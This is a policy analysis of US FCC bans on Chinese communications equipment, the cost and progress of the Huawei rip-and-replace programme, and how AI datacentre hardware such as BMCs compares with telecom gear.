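| Radio modules | Adopted October 2025 | New devices containing a listed company's radio unit | Other chips |
| Older models | July 2026 | Import and sale | Installed equipment, cameras for unrestricted uses |
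| Parts | 13 October 2026 | New devices containing a listed company's chips | Software, devices already authorised |

### Models approved before the ban

For more than three years after November 2022, dealers could lawfully import any Huawei or Hikvision model that the FCC had already authorised. The think tank FDD told the FCC that these models were often "functionally identical" to the newer, banned ones. It is hard to see a security reason for refusing a camera while allowing imports of an almost identical one from two years earlier.

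In October 2025 the FCC adopted a procedure for closing this gap, and it first used the procedure on equipment listed up to 2024. The process took three months, from a public notice on 27 March 2026 to a decision on 26 June. The FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) halted imports and sales ten days after official publication. It left the authorisations in place, so owners can lawfully keep using the equipment they already have.

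Dealers complained to the FCC about the cost of the ban. One installer said Hikvision accounted for all its revenue, and a distributor reported holding $200,000 of Hikvision stock. The agency refused to phase in the ban because a delay would encourage importers to flood the market. It also rejected a request from Hytera's parent company to exempt spare parts and replacements. Owners may keep their radios and cameras but will find them harder to repair, so the ban will gradually push the equipment out of use without a removal order or compensation.

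Hikvision told the *South China Morning Post* that the decision was "not based on technical evidence or findings" (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*). The complaint is partly fair because the FCC relied on earlier findings by Congress and the Commerce Department and did not test any cameras. Hikvision is also challenging the FCC's power to limit old authorisations, but the judges at a hearing "did not seem persuaded", according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

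Congress restricted Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera equipment only for public safety, government buildings, critical infrastructure and other national security uses. The FCC therefore lets dealers import older Hikvision cameras for a coffee shop but not for a police station. It will not authorise new models for anyone until it has approved the manufacturer's plan to keep them out of restricted uses, and by June 2026 it had approved no such plan. As a result, a coffee shop could buy an old Hikvision design but not a new one, even though the new one might well have had better security.

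The FCC said it could not approve any plan until it had replaced the definition of critical infrastructure that the D.C. Circuit struck down in 2024. It adopted a new one on 22 July 2026, covering systems "so vital" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country. It kept the 16 sectors and 55 functions from the old definition as guidance but dropped everything merely "connected to" them. Hikvision said the new definition differed little in practice from the old one and proposed a list of ten kinds of system. A list would be much easier for a camera dealer to apply, but the FCC objected that Hikvision's version left out vital systems in communications, health care and other sectors.

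The ban on older models does not yet cover drones or routers, because the FCC limited it to equipment listed in 2024 or earlier. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site that opposes the restrictions, points out that the agency could move that date with another public notice and a 30-day comment period.

### Chips inside other companies' products

Until recently the FCC would authorise another company's camera even if its main processor came from Huawei. In October 2025 the agency began to close this gap by barring devices that contain a listed company's modular transmitter, a ready-made radio unit. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), adopted on 22 July, extends the ban to "logic-bearing" hardware.

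A component counts as logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, which includes practically every modern chip. The FCC chose that number, the bottom of the radio spectrum it regulates, to stay within its authority over interference, and it has nothing to do with spying. A plastic case, a plain battery cell or a bare motor does not count, but the circuit that manages the battery probably does. The FCC's examples of logic-bearing components include baseboard management controllers, the small computers inside servers that let administrators control them remotely.

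Under the rule, officials must refuse to authorise a device that contains a listed company's chip if they would have refused it had that company made the whole device. Huawei's entry covers all its telecom and video surveillance equipment, so one Huawei chip is enough to keep a new security camera off the market.

The rule took effect on 13 October 2026, and the FCC announced the first refusals nine days later. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) identifies them as a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the devices potential spyware, and the agency quoted HiSilicon's marketing, which described its products as "designed for the surveillance market". But many harmless cameras are also made for that market, and Smalley's report mentions no hidden function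 in either device. The FCC refused them because of who made the chips.

Other manufacturers may have trouble telling which chips to avoid. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* notes that there is no central list of the companies whose components trigger a refusal. HiSilicon's link to Huawei is well known, but a small affiliate of a listed company might be hard to recognise.

CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, wanted the FCC to restrict only parts that can redirect or read users' data. The agency replied that a compromised encryption chip could cause serious harm without doing either, and cited a 2022 attack that wiped satellite modems in Europe. That attack came over the network and did not need a planted chip, so it is evidence of how much damage a remote shutdown can do, but not of how likely a chip is to cause one.

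Chris McGuire's comment on the proposal asked the FCC to also cover software and firmware from listed companies. The agency declined for now, citing a lack of support in the comments and the difficulty of enforcement. The omission is probably the largest gap in the rule. A maker can change a device's firmware after the sale but not its chips' circuits, so a device with Taiwanese chips and Huawei firmware may deserve more suspicion than one with a HiSilicon chip and American firmware.

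Chips from Chinese companies that are not on the Covered List also escape the ban. The FCC considered barring components from every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction but found little support and large practical problems. It also said it could not add a group of chipmakers that Congress has restricted in federal purchasing to the list without a determination from another body. The listings of foreign-made drones and routers do not cover their producers' chips either.

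The FCC expects few manufacturers to need new designs, because listed companies supply a relatively small share of the components in the American market. If so, the rule removes little existing risk and is mostly useful for keeping that share from growing.

### Relabelled equipment

Relabelled equipment is made by one company and sold under another's brand. Some of the vulnerable Dahua cameras of 2017 reached buyers this way. The FCC said in 2022 that a new label does not change a product's status, but the agency still has to find out who made the product.

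The FCC's own procedures make rebranded products harder to trace. A company can put its own brand on a certified product and obtain a separate identification number without new tests, as long as the electronics are identical. The FCC then receives no statement linking the two products. If one turns out to be dangerous, officials have no quick way to find other versions of it.

Eken's doorbell cameras, which are not on the Covered List, show how a company could use this procedure to evade scrutiny. In February 2024 researchers disclosed that strangers could view images from the doorbells, and an FCC commissioner began asking questions. Within weeks a company called Converge Beauty obtained new identification numbers for identical doorbells without submitting new tests. Eken employees had signed its application.

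Companies can also misstate where they make a product. In July 2026 the FCC threatened to revoke Odyssey Robot's authorisations because the company had allegedly claimed that its foreign-made drones came from the United States. Odyssey had named an American assembler, which the rules did not require, and the assembler told officials that it had not built the drones. If Odyssey had not named an assembler, the FCC would probably not have noticed.

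The agency has proposed making applicants submit signed lists of every component and piece of software in a device, with the producer and place of production. The list would help honest manufacturers find a HiSilicon chip they had overlooked. A manufacturer could still lie, but officials would have more details to check.

It also has to settle what "produced by" means when several companies contribute. Its guidance since 2025 has been that a company probably produced a device if it had substantial control over any major stage, including design, manufacture or assembly. Eagle Electronics, an American maker of communication modules, wants an exception for devices based on foreign designs if an American company alone controls the design from then on and compiles, signs and delivers the firmware. Its rival Telit Cinterion wants the definition broadened to include anyone who signs the firmware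 or runs the update system.

Both companies stand to gain from their own proposals, but they agree that control of updates matters a great deal. Eagle's exception would also require an independent security evaluation. This would be essential because a flaw in the original design could remain in a product even after foreign companies could no longer update it.

Online shops are another weak point. The FCC (2026) says a campaign with the main platforms has removed more than four million unauthorised devices from sale. Its July order makes marketplaces show a device's identification number beside the product, with exceptions for small sellers and used goods. A marketplace that never handles the product only has to check that the number is genuine, not that it belongs to the device pictured. The penalties for ignoring the agency are small. Law360's *FCC Floats $200K In Fines Over 'Covered List'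 Probes* reported that in July 2026 the agency proposed about $200,000 in fines for eight companies that had allegedly failed to answer its letters.

### Exceptions and private networks

Foreign producers of drones, routers, inverters and robots can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which lets the FCC authorise their products. Eleven drone makers had approvals by early June 2026, none of them Chinese, according to DroneXL. Netgear, Adtran and Amazon obtained approvals for routers in April. The system mostly separates companies that officials already trust from those they don't, and is closer to licensing than to a ban. Because the approvals are temporary, companies that depend on them have a strong reason to move their factories as officials ask.

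The FCC has also let manufacturers change the hardware of older products. From May 2026 it granted one-year waivers for consumer routers, including some supplied by AT&T, because shortages had made the original parts unavailable. In October it granted the first such waiver for a robot. The router waivers kept broadband equipment available, but each waiver lets a manufacturer change the hardware inside a product whose new versions the government considers an unacceptable risk.

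Most AI datacentres are private networks, which are harder to police than public ones because their owners need not accept subsidies or report to a telecoms regulator. In 2025 Carr said that some companies on the Covered List appeared to be doing business in the United States on a "private or 'unregulated' basis", according to Security Boulevard's *FCC Tightens the Squeeze on Banned Chinese Telecom Companies* (2025). FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) urged the FCC to stop listed companies from providing domestic telecom services under its blanket permission and to bar American carriers from connecting with them. That would limit the services listed companies can sell, but it would not affect equipment that private owners installed years ago. The router listing doesn't help either, because it excludes routers made for businesses.

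### Updates for devices already installed

The largest gap in an import ban is equipment that is already installed, and the FCC nearly made that equipment more dangerous. In October 2025 it barred makers of covered equipment from modifying models it had already authorised. The rule was meant to stop listed companies from putting banned designs into approved products, but it also covered many software and firmware updates, which count as modifications.

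The rule seemed manageable while the Covered List consisted mainly of named companies. Then the FCC began to list whole product types, starting with foreign-made drones and routers. Millions of devices in American homes became covered equipment at once, and their makers would have lost the right to fix security flaws in them. Without those fixes, the routers would have become steadily easier to hack, even though the FCC had listed them partly because hackers had broken into them.

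The FCC's engineers therefore suspended the restriction, for drones in January 2026 and for routers on the day the FCC listed them. The router waiver was to run until 1 March 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned that routers already in homes might miss critical updates if it lapsed. In May 2026 the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) moved both expiry dates to at least 1 January 2029. It also extended the waiver to larger software changes that manufacturers must report to the agency. The FCC has since proposed to make the permission permanent.

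The FCC was clearly right to allow updates for foreign-made routers in general, even though this lets manufacturers keep changing the devices. Hackers constantly exploit old flaws, most of the manufacturers are not suspected of wrongdoing, and a malicious update to a popular router would be reckless because it might soon be discovered.

The balance is less clear when officials distrust a specific company. The waiver covers only the listed drones, drone parts and routers, so it does not help owners of Huawei or Hikvision equipment. Under the July order, listed companies must apply for full certification to make any change to their products, and the FCC cannot certify covered equipment. If a security fix counts as a change, Hikvision seems unable to lawfully issue one for a camera in an American police station. But attackers were still exploiting a 2017 flaw in Hikvision cameras in 2026, and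 the standard remedy was to install the company's own update.

The FCC is seeking comment on whether to allow basic updates even for covered equipment. It could require an independent laboratory to examine the new firmware first, though Britain's experience with Huawei suggests such checks would be slow. Owners who cannot replace a camera soon can reduce the danger from hackers and hostile updates by disconnecting it from the internet and recording its footage locally.

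## Removing installed equipment and what it cost

An import ban doesn't remove the Huawei equipment already on thousands of masts, which could stay there for another decade. To remove it, an operator usually has to build a second network alongside the first, move its customers across, and then dismantle the old one. Governments have handled the cost differently. The United States pays its smaller carriers to do the work, Britain ordered operators to do it at their own expense, and Germany gave operators more time and asked them to replace less.

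### The American bill

The US programme, usually called rip and replace, reimburses smaller carriers for removing, replacing and destroying Huawei and ZTE equipment. In 2020 the FCC estimated from carriers' figures that this would cost about $1.8 billion. Congress appropriated $1.9 billion that December, but carriers then asked for $5.6 billion. The FCC approved $4.98 billion of this as reasonable, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

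| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | FCC's first estimate of the cost | $1.8 billion |
| December 2020 | Congress's appropriation | $1.9 billion |
| Early 2022 | Carriers' requests | $5.6 billion |
| July 2022 | Estimates approved by the FCC | $4.98 billion |
| March 2025 | FCC's loan from the Treasury | $3.08 billion |
| 29 May 2026 | Claims approved for payment so far | $1.49 billion |
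| June 2026 | Winning bids in the auction that repaid the loan | $3.57 billion |

The first estimate was probably so low because a Huawei radio is only part of what has to change. Northern Michigan University, one of the recipients, needed steel for three new towers. Nemont Telephone Cooperative had to check whether its existing structures could carry the replacement equipment. Gogo, which provides internet service to business aircraft, needed new software, flight tests and certification from the aviation regulator, and it could not run its old and new networks at the same time.

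The appropriation covered 38 per cent of the approved estimates. The FCC gave the money to companies with no more than two million customers and turned down Level 3, a larger network company, which raised each smaller carrier's share slightly, to 39.5 per cent. The law still required these carriers to remove all their Huawei and ZTE equipment. Many removed equipment on the promise of repayment and paid for the work themselves, according to The Next Web's *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B* (2026).

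In December 2024 Congress authorised the FCC to borrow $3.08 billion, and the FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025. In April it raised every active smaller carrier's allocation to 100 per cent of the carrier's approved estimate. It gave Level 3 the remainder, just under 30 per cent of that company's estimate. Carriers with full allocations may still have to pay some costs themselves, because the FCC approved their estimates in 2022 and some now report higher prices.

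The programme as a whole never ran out of cash. By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress's original appropriation. But the shortage still delayed the work, because a carrier that could count on only 39.5 per cent of its costs could not safely sign a contract for a whole new network. A large part of the money went unspent in the meantime.

It is unclear whether the final bill will reach $4.98 billion. From the end of November 2025 to the end of May 2026, the FCC approved only about $158 million in claims. At that rate, paying the rest of the approved estimates would take about 11 years. But many late claims are likely, because some of the biggest projects are still under way and carriers can file for months after they finish the work. Some of the estimates may also have been too high.

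Congress had planned from the start for the FCC to repay the loan by auctioning a set of mid-band wireless licences, known as AWS-3, that the agency had sold before and got back after the buyers defaulted. Bidding ran from 2 to 23 June 2026, and seven bidders won 200 licences for $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). The FCC (2026) said up to $3.3 billion would cover borrowing for rip and replace and for some Commerce Department programmes. By 8 September it had returned the $3.08 billion to the Treasury, according to Krishnan's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

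The auction raised money to repay the loan that had funded the programme. It gave carriers no new money, since they had already had their full allocations for more than a year, so The Next Web was wrong to write that it gave the programme "the cash to keep going". The removal still cost taxpayers money, because the proceeds of spectrum auctions normally go to the Treasury anyway. But the FCC's general power to hold auctions had lapsed, and Congress made a one-off exception for these licences. Without the need to fund the removal, the government might have waited longer to sell them.

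### From application to proof of destruction

A carrier began its application by listing its Huawei and ZTE equipment and estimating the replacement cost, using either an FCC price catalogue or its own documents. Once the FCC had approved the application and set an allocation, the carrier could order new equipment and submit invoices. The accounting firm Ernst & Young reviews the invoices for the FCC, checking whether companies normally incur such a cost when they change suppliers, what the alternatives would have cost, and how the new equipment's functions compare with those of the old. The last check is meant to stop carriers from getting a much better network at public expense, but it requires judgement because a 2026 radio will nearly always do more than the 2014 radio it replaces.

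By the end of May 2026 carriers had submitted 57,743 claims. They must also report on their progress every 90 days and on their spending twice a year. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026) lists the final steps. Its dates apply to smaller carriers that did not get extra time.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Remove, replace and destroy all the equipment | 8 May 2026 |
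| Certify that the work is complete | 18 May 2026 |
| Send in the last claims | 5 September 2026, or up to 3 January 2027 on request |
| File a final spending report | 4 November 2026 |
| Ask for closeout, the FCC's final review | After the spending report |
| Site visit | Usually during closeout |

A carrier that has not finished can certify that the work is still under way, and then has 60 days to file an updated certificate. Ernst & Young visits every carrier that received money at some point to confirm that the carrier used it properly and destroyed the old equipment. The carrier must then keep its records for at least ten years.

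The programme includes destroying removed equipment because a Huawei base station still works after a carrier takes it down, and someone could install it elsewhere. Proof that the equipment is gone depends heavily on the carrier's own records. Texas 10, a small Texas provider, certified that it had disposed of everything, although it had lost some equipment and never found it. It admitted this and paid $10,000, according to the FCC's *Texas 10, LLC* (2026). Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reported that a Utah provider that could not confirm it had properly destroyed its equipment agreed to pay $11,000.

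These are small sums in a programme where the average application is worth tens of millions of dollars. But Texas 10 had not claimed money for the lost equipment, and it cooperated once the FCC asked. A much harsher penalty might persuade the next carrier to keep quiet. The FCC can also demand all its money back and bar a company from other subsidies.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed fining Stealth Communications, a New York internet provider, $14,000 for allegedly turning inspectors away from two sites the previous November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Proposes Fine Against ISP Over 'Rip and Replace' Inspection Dispute* (2026). Three weeks before proposing the fine, the agency had given the company six more months to finish its rip-and-replace work.

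### How much American carriers have finished

By 15 June 2026, smaller carriers had certified that the work was complete for 53 of their 126 applications (42 per cent). Only 12 applications had been through closeout, so the FCC had fully checked fewer than a quarter of the certificates.

Progress over the previous six months is harder to measure, because the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025) has two counts of 13. Carriers had certified 13 applications as complete, and 13 recipients had begun closeout, seven of which had finished it. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) cited the number that had begun closeout, while its *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) cited the number of completed projects. Both are correct, but the rise from 13 to 53 exaggerates recent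 progress, because some carriers had certified their work before the extra money arrived in 2025 and the FCC left them out of the December count until they certified again.

The FCC's estimates of finished work are a better guide, because the December estimate includes carriers that had reported finishing but had not yet certified it. The estimates rose from 21 per cent in December to 42 per cent in June. The December figure may be too low, because the FCC says it covers the certified recipients and 23 others, which would be at least 36 of the 126 applications, or 29 per cent.

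The number of applications is also a rough measure of how much equipment is gone. NE Colorado Cellular, which trades as Viaero Wireless, filed 22 of the 126. On 1 May the FCC gave Viaero and 26 other recipients, which together held 65 applications, up to six more months. In June it granted extensions to four more recipients, with five applications, according to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026). More than half of the applications therefore had extended deadlines.

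Most of those deadlines fell on or just before 8 November 2026. The FCC had said in May that it expected to grant no further extensions, but *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had recently granted some. Viaero had promised to remove all its Huawei equipment by the end of 2026, about seven weeks after its new deadline. Level 3 has until 27 May 2027. The FCC must report to Congress every 180 days, so its ninth report is due in mid-December 2026.

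### Why the work took so long

The law gave each carrier one year from its first payment to finish removing the equipment. Almost four years after the FCC approved the applications, more than half of the projects were unfinished. Lack of money was the main reason until 2025. By December of that year carriers had stopped mentioning it, though other problems remained.

| Problem | Carriers reporting it, June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
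|---|---|---|---|
| Late or scarce equipment | 39% | 17% | 35% |
| Shortage of workers | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| Weather | 17% | 4% | 15% |
| Permits and access to sites | Not given | Not given | 11% |

The increases in 2026 don't necessarily mean that conditions got worse. Carriers stop filing updates when they finish, so the 80 updates behind the last column are weighted toward the hardest projects. A carrier can also report several problems at once. When the FCC granted the 27 extensions in May, it chose the strongest reason in each case: supply delays for 13 recipients, permits for seven, weather for three, access to customers' homes for two, and a freeze on the recipient's payments for the other two.

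Some of the supply delays came from the AI boom. Viaero said that datacentre construction had made power distribution units hard to get. WorldCell Solutions could not get servers and switches because of a worldwide shortage of memory chips. Other delays had more ordinary causes. Pine Telephone lost several months because its supplier specified a router that was incompatible with Pine's network.

Small delays can hold up the replacement of a whole network. Viaero's crews could not start on a site until every part had arrived. Point Broadband had to remove Huawei devices from 1,500 customers' homes before it could replace the Huawei routers that served them, and it could not force customers to let it in. Mark Twain Communications had already bought and installed a replacement for its Huawei system when it learned it would have to move to a successor product.

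The weather and permit problems were mostly in the rural places where small carriers bought Huawei equipment. Union Telephone, which had 115 sites on government or tribal land, said a typical permit took 15 months and one had taken 51. Copper Valley Wireless in Alaska had to ship equipment by barge and then fly it to some towers by helicopter. Pine Belt Cellular could not remove equipment from one tower until autumn because a migratory bird had nested on it.

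A tougher deadline would not have solved many of these problems. It might have made carriers order equipment earlier, but it could also have forced some to switch off the old network before the new one was ready. Industry groups warned that the May deadline could disrupt rural service, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests*. The FCC refused two extension requests in March for lack of detail, but granted one of the two companies, WorldCell, an extension when it reapplied with more evidence.

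An unfinished project isn't necessarily a continuing security risk. At least six of the 27 recipients had already taken all their Huawei or ZTE equipment out of use. Advantage Cellular had removed everything and was waiting for three replacement parts. Flat Wireless had destroyed all its Huawei equipment but could not finish its new network because the FCC had frozen its payments. A government mainly worried about Huawei could consider these projects almost done, but the carriers' customers could not.

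### Britain and Germany

In July 2020 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's digital secretary, gave the House of Commons separate estimates for restricting purchases of Huawei equipment and for removing it. The cap on Huawei equipment, announced that January, had already delayed 5G by a year and would cost up to £1 billion, he said. Banning new purchases would add another year and up to £500 million. Removing Huawei equipment from 5G networks by 2027 would add hundreds of millions of pounds and some further delay. He put the total at up to £2 billion and two to three years of delay.

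By this estimate, most of the cost came from limiting what operators could buy rather than from removing installed equipment. Operators would have paid much of the cost of those limits even if the government had let them keep all their Huawei radios.

BT estimated in January 2020 that the cap would cost it £500 million over five years. In July it said it could meet the stricter rules without exceeding that amount. The long deadline probably explains much of why the estimate did not rise, since an operator replaces its radio equipment every several years anyway and can often switch suppliers then. Shortly before the decision, BT and Vodafone executives had told MPs that they would need at least five years, and preferably seven, to avoid outages. Vodafone put the cost of a faster removal in the low billions of pounds.

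The core was the most urgent part, but BT reportedly missed even the extended deadline of December 2023 for removing Huawei equipment from it. By then most of BT's core traffic no longer depended on that equipment, and the rest was mainly from older 2G and 3G services. The deadline for removing Huawei equipment from all parts of 5G networks, including the masts, is still the end of 2027. Britain publishes nothing as detailed as the FCC's reports to Congress, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether operators will meet that deadline.

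The American programme approved almost $5 billion for mostly small companies, while Britain expected to pay much less for national networks. The figures measure different things. The FCC pays for a replacement network, including labour and sometimes new towers, often in remote places. Dowden's estimate covered only the extra cost beyond what operators would have spent anyway. If a carrier's Huawei equipment was already near the end of its life, replacing it would cost much more by the American measure than by the British one.

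Germany asked its operators to remove less equipment. In July 2024 the government agreed with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica that the operators would remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026 and replace the two companies' software for managing the radio and transport networks by the end of 2029. The Huawei antennas and base stations can stay. The first deadline should be fairly easy to meet, because the operators had already largely kept Chinese equipment out of their 5G cores.

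Germany's choice makes some sense if the greatest danger is that someone could control thousands of masts at once through the management system. But the base stations will still run Huawei firmware and need Huawei's updates, so Huawei will keep much of the power that worried governments. Cost and fear of Chinese retaliation help explain the compromise. By one estimate, 33 to 40 per cent of the 5G equipment in Europe comes from Chinese companies. Germany and Spain have led the opposition to an EU-wide ban, according to The Next Web.

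### Cameras

Replacing a camera is much simpler than replacing a base station, and the owner can do it one device at a time. The hard part is finding them all. In Australia, that took Senator Paterson's questions to one department after another. Britain's 2022 instructions to departments came with no fund for replacements.

American camera owners get no help either, because rip and replace covers only Huawei and ZTE equipment. A police station with Hikvision cameras has to pay to replace them itself. Section 889 also costs federal contractors money, because each has to check whether it uses any restricted equipment, even if it turns out to have none. When officials issued the rule for contractors in 2020, they expected it to cost companies billions of dollars in the first year. Much of that pays for searching and paperwork, and an accurate inventory would be useful whatever the government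 banned next.

### Slower networks and fewer suppliers

The largest costs may be indirect, such as delays to new networks. In 2019 the consultancy Assembly estimated that restrictions on Huawei could delay British 5G by 18 to 24 months and cost the economy £4.5 billion to £6.8 billion. Mobile UK, the operators' trade association, commissioned the study and opposed a ban, so the figures are probably too high. They also depend on the value of having 5G early. Many customers have noticed little difference from 4G, which suggests that a delay of a year or two did less harm than the industry feared.

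In rural America, the removal work competed with other network projects for tower crews. New Wave, an internet provider in central Illinois, could not find crews because several federal broadband programmes were hiring them at the same time. Viaero had to compete with large carriers. The government was paying for rural networks to be both replaced and extended, and the shortage of crews slowed at least the replacement work.

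Having fewer suppliers can also raise prices for years after the removal is complete. Oxford Economics estimated in 2019 that excluding a major supplier would raise a country's spending on 5G networks by 8 to 29 per cent over a decade. Huawei paid for that study, and the range is too wide to be much use as a forecast. But an increase is plausible, because a Western operator without Huawei and ZTE has few large suppliers of mobile equipment, mainly Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung.

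The loss is worse for buyers that need something unusual. Plateau Telecommunications needed 3,000 devices for customers' homes, and its supplier stopped making them during the project. Plateau found another supplier and had ordered 800 devices by the spring of 2026. A small carrier has little influence over what a large manufacturer makes. Huawei had attracted such carriers because its equipment was cheap and worked well.

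### The security gained

No published study appears to measure how much safer these networks became. The FCC's performance targets for rip and replace cover how quickly staff review claims and how much money is paid improperly. The FCC meets both easily. Reviewers start on a new claim within two days on average, and the FCC has judged fewer than 0.1 per cent of payments improper. These results suggest that the reimbursement office is well run, but they would be the same if the Huawei equipment had posed no security risk.

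The best argument for the programme is the equipment's location. In 2022 CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that the FBI had concluded that Huawei equipment on rural masts near American military bases could capture or disrupt defence communications, though it was unclear whether anyone had done so. If the FBI was right, a small carrier's few towers beside a missile base might matter more than hundreds elsewhere, and that reasoning would have put carriers near such bases first. The FCC instead prioritised carriers with the fewest customers.

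One could apply the FCC's reasoning from its subsidy rule and ask how large a disruption the removal would have to prevent to justify its cost. The approved $4.98 billion is a little under 0.02 per cent of annual US output, so preventing a single disruption of that size would be enough. But this assumes that the equipment could have caused such a disruption, and that an attacker could not have caused it some other way. Salt Typhoon got into much larger carriers without relying on Huawei equipment.

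Carriers have removed a great deal of Huawei and ZTE hardware that ran for years in real networks, including some near sensitive places. Engineers could have gathered some evidence by examining a sample for altered firmware or undocumented parts before it was destroyed. American agencies may have done this in secret, but none of the steps the FCC requires, from application to closeout, includes such an inspection.

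## Which parts of an AI datacentre resemble telecom equipment and cameras

American carriers have spent years removing Huawei equipment from their networks. Many AI datacentres are new or still under construction, so a government could ban a distrusted supplier's products before anyone installs them. It would have to decide which products to worry about, because a malicious camera maker could do far less harm to an AI developer than a malicious chip maker.

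Governments worried about telecom equipment because its maker can change the firmware remotely, other people's data passes through it, and operators had few other suppliers. Few parts of an AI datacentre share all three features.

### From the accelerator to the camera

The table lists the main parts in order of how directly each can reach the computation.

| Part | Main makers | Runs firmware? | Can it communicate outside? | Are there other suppliers? |
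|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and their memory | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory | Yes | Only through the server | Few, and most depend on TSMC |
| Server boards and BMCs | Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Taiwanese contract manufacturers. ASPEED makes most BMC chips | Yes | Yes, because administrators need remote access | Many for boards, few for BMC chips |
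| Network cards and switches | Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Arista | Yes | Yes, at the edge of the site | Several |
| Optical transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent | Yes, a small amount | Only through the switch or card that holds them | Yes, but with too little capacity |
| Power and cooling controls | Schneider Electric, Vertiv, Eaton | Yes | Often, for remote monitoring | Many |
| Cameras | Hikvision, Dahua, Axis, Hanwha | Yes | Often | Many |

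An accelerator has to hold a model's weights in readable form while it computes with them, so a malicious one could in principle steal or corrupt them more directly than any other part. But it has no outside connection of its own, so any stolen data would have to pass through the server and the network, where the operator might notice it. American developers mostly buy accelerators designed by American companies, so their main foreign risk is losing access to the factories in Taiwan. China's position is closer to Britain's with Huawei, since Nvidia is subject to a government that Beijing distrusts.

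Network cards and switches do much the same work as routers in a telephone network, and they carry the same risks. Every message between machines passes through them, and a network card can usually read parts of its server's memory directly. But the main suppliers to American datacentres are not Chinese, and the Salt Typhoon hackers showed that poorly maintained American equipment can be just as useful to an intruder.

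Power and cooling controls can stop a datacentre's computation, though they can't read a model's weights. The American ban on foreign-produced inverters does little to prevent such a shutdown, because it applies only to grid-connected inverters that contain, or are designed to accept, a component for remote communication or control (Arnold & Porter, *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security*, 2026). A backup power system that supplies only the datacentre's own machines therefore seems to fall outside the ban, even if its maker can access it remotely. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists datacentres among the projects affected by a later executive order on foreign-produced equipment for the bulk power system.

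Of the equipment in an AI datacentre, cameras are the least connected to the computation and the easiest to replace. But they can show someone planning to enter the building who works there and when a room is empty. Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that physical access deserves more attention. Colocation datacentres, where several companies rent racks in the same building, make up more than 90 per cent of public datacentres and hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Short-term contractors often swap the servers there, and a dishonest one could replace a component with an altered copy.

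Shah and Feldman give no example of anyone doing this to an AI company. If it happened, a list of untrusted suppliers would not help, because the altered component could carry a trusted brand. The attack would be like interdiction, except that the tampering would happen after delivery.

### Why the BMC is the closest match

Datacentre operators, like mobile carriers, have too many machines to send a technician to each one that freezes. Nearly every server therefore contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer with its own processor, firmware and network connection. The BMC works even when the server is off, and an administrator in another city can use it to restart the server, check its temperature or install a new operating system.

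Like a base station, a BMC needs updates for years after the sale, usually from the manufacturer. It is even more like the management software that German operators agreed to replace by 2029, because it lets one administrator control a very large number of machines. An intruder who gained the same control could shut the servers down or use them to reach the models running on them.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, a BMC firmware package that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw could let a stranger take control of a server, and it received the maximum severity score of 10, the same as the 2017 Hikvision flaw. The affected models included HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight Nvidia accelerators. Researchers found about a thousand potentially vulnerable servers that anyone could reach over the internet.

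AMI had released a fix a week earlier, but each server manufacturer had to adapt it for its own models, and each owner then had to install it, which usually meant planning some downtime. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. CISA did not identify the attackers or their victims.

In January 2025 Supermicro fixed a flaw that Nvidia's researchers had found in how its BMCs check new firmware. In September the security company Binarly reported that an attacker could get around the fix and disclosed a second flaw of the same kind. Both flaws were less severe than the MegaRAC flaw because an attacker would already need administrator access to the BMC, but malicious firmware installed this way could survive a complete reinstallation of the server's operating system. Supermicro released new firmware.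 Vodafone had also found by retesting that a supplier's fix had not worked, though nobody has suggested that Supermicro misled its customers.

In the third case, Binarly reported in April 2024 that some BMCs from Intel and Lenovo contained an outdated version of lighttpd, an open-source web server, with a known type of security flaw. The lighttpd developers had fixed the flaw in 2018 without announcing it as a security problem, so firmware makers missed the fix. Intel and Lenovo did not plan to fix the affected models because those models were out of support. The flaw was only moderately serious, but British inspectors had criticised Huawei for also leaving outdated open-source software in its products, which suggests that at least some of Huawei's faults were common in the industry.

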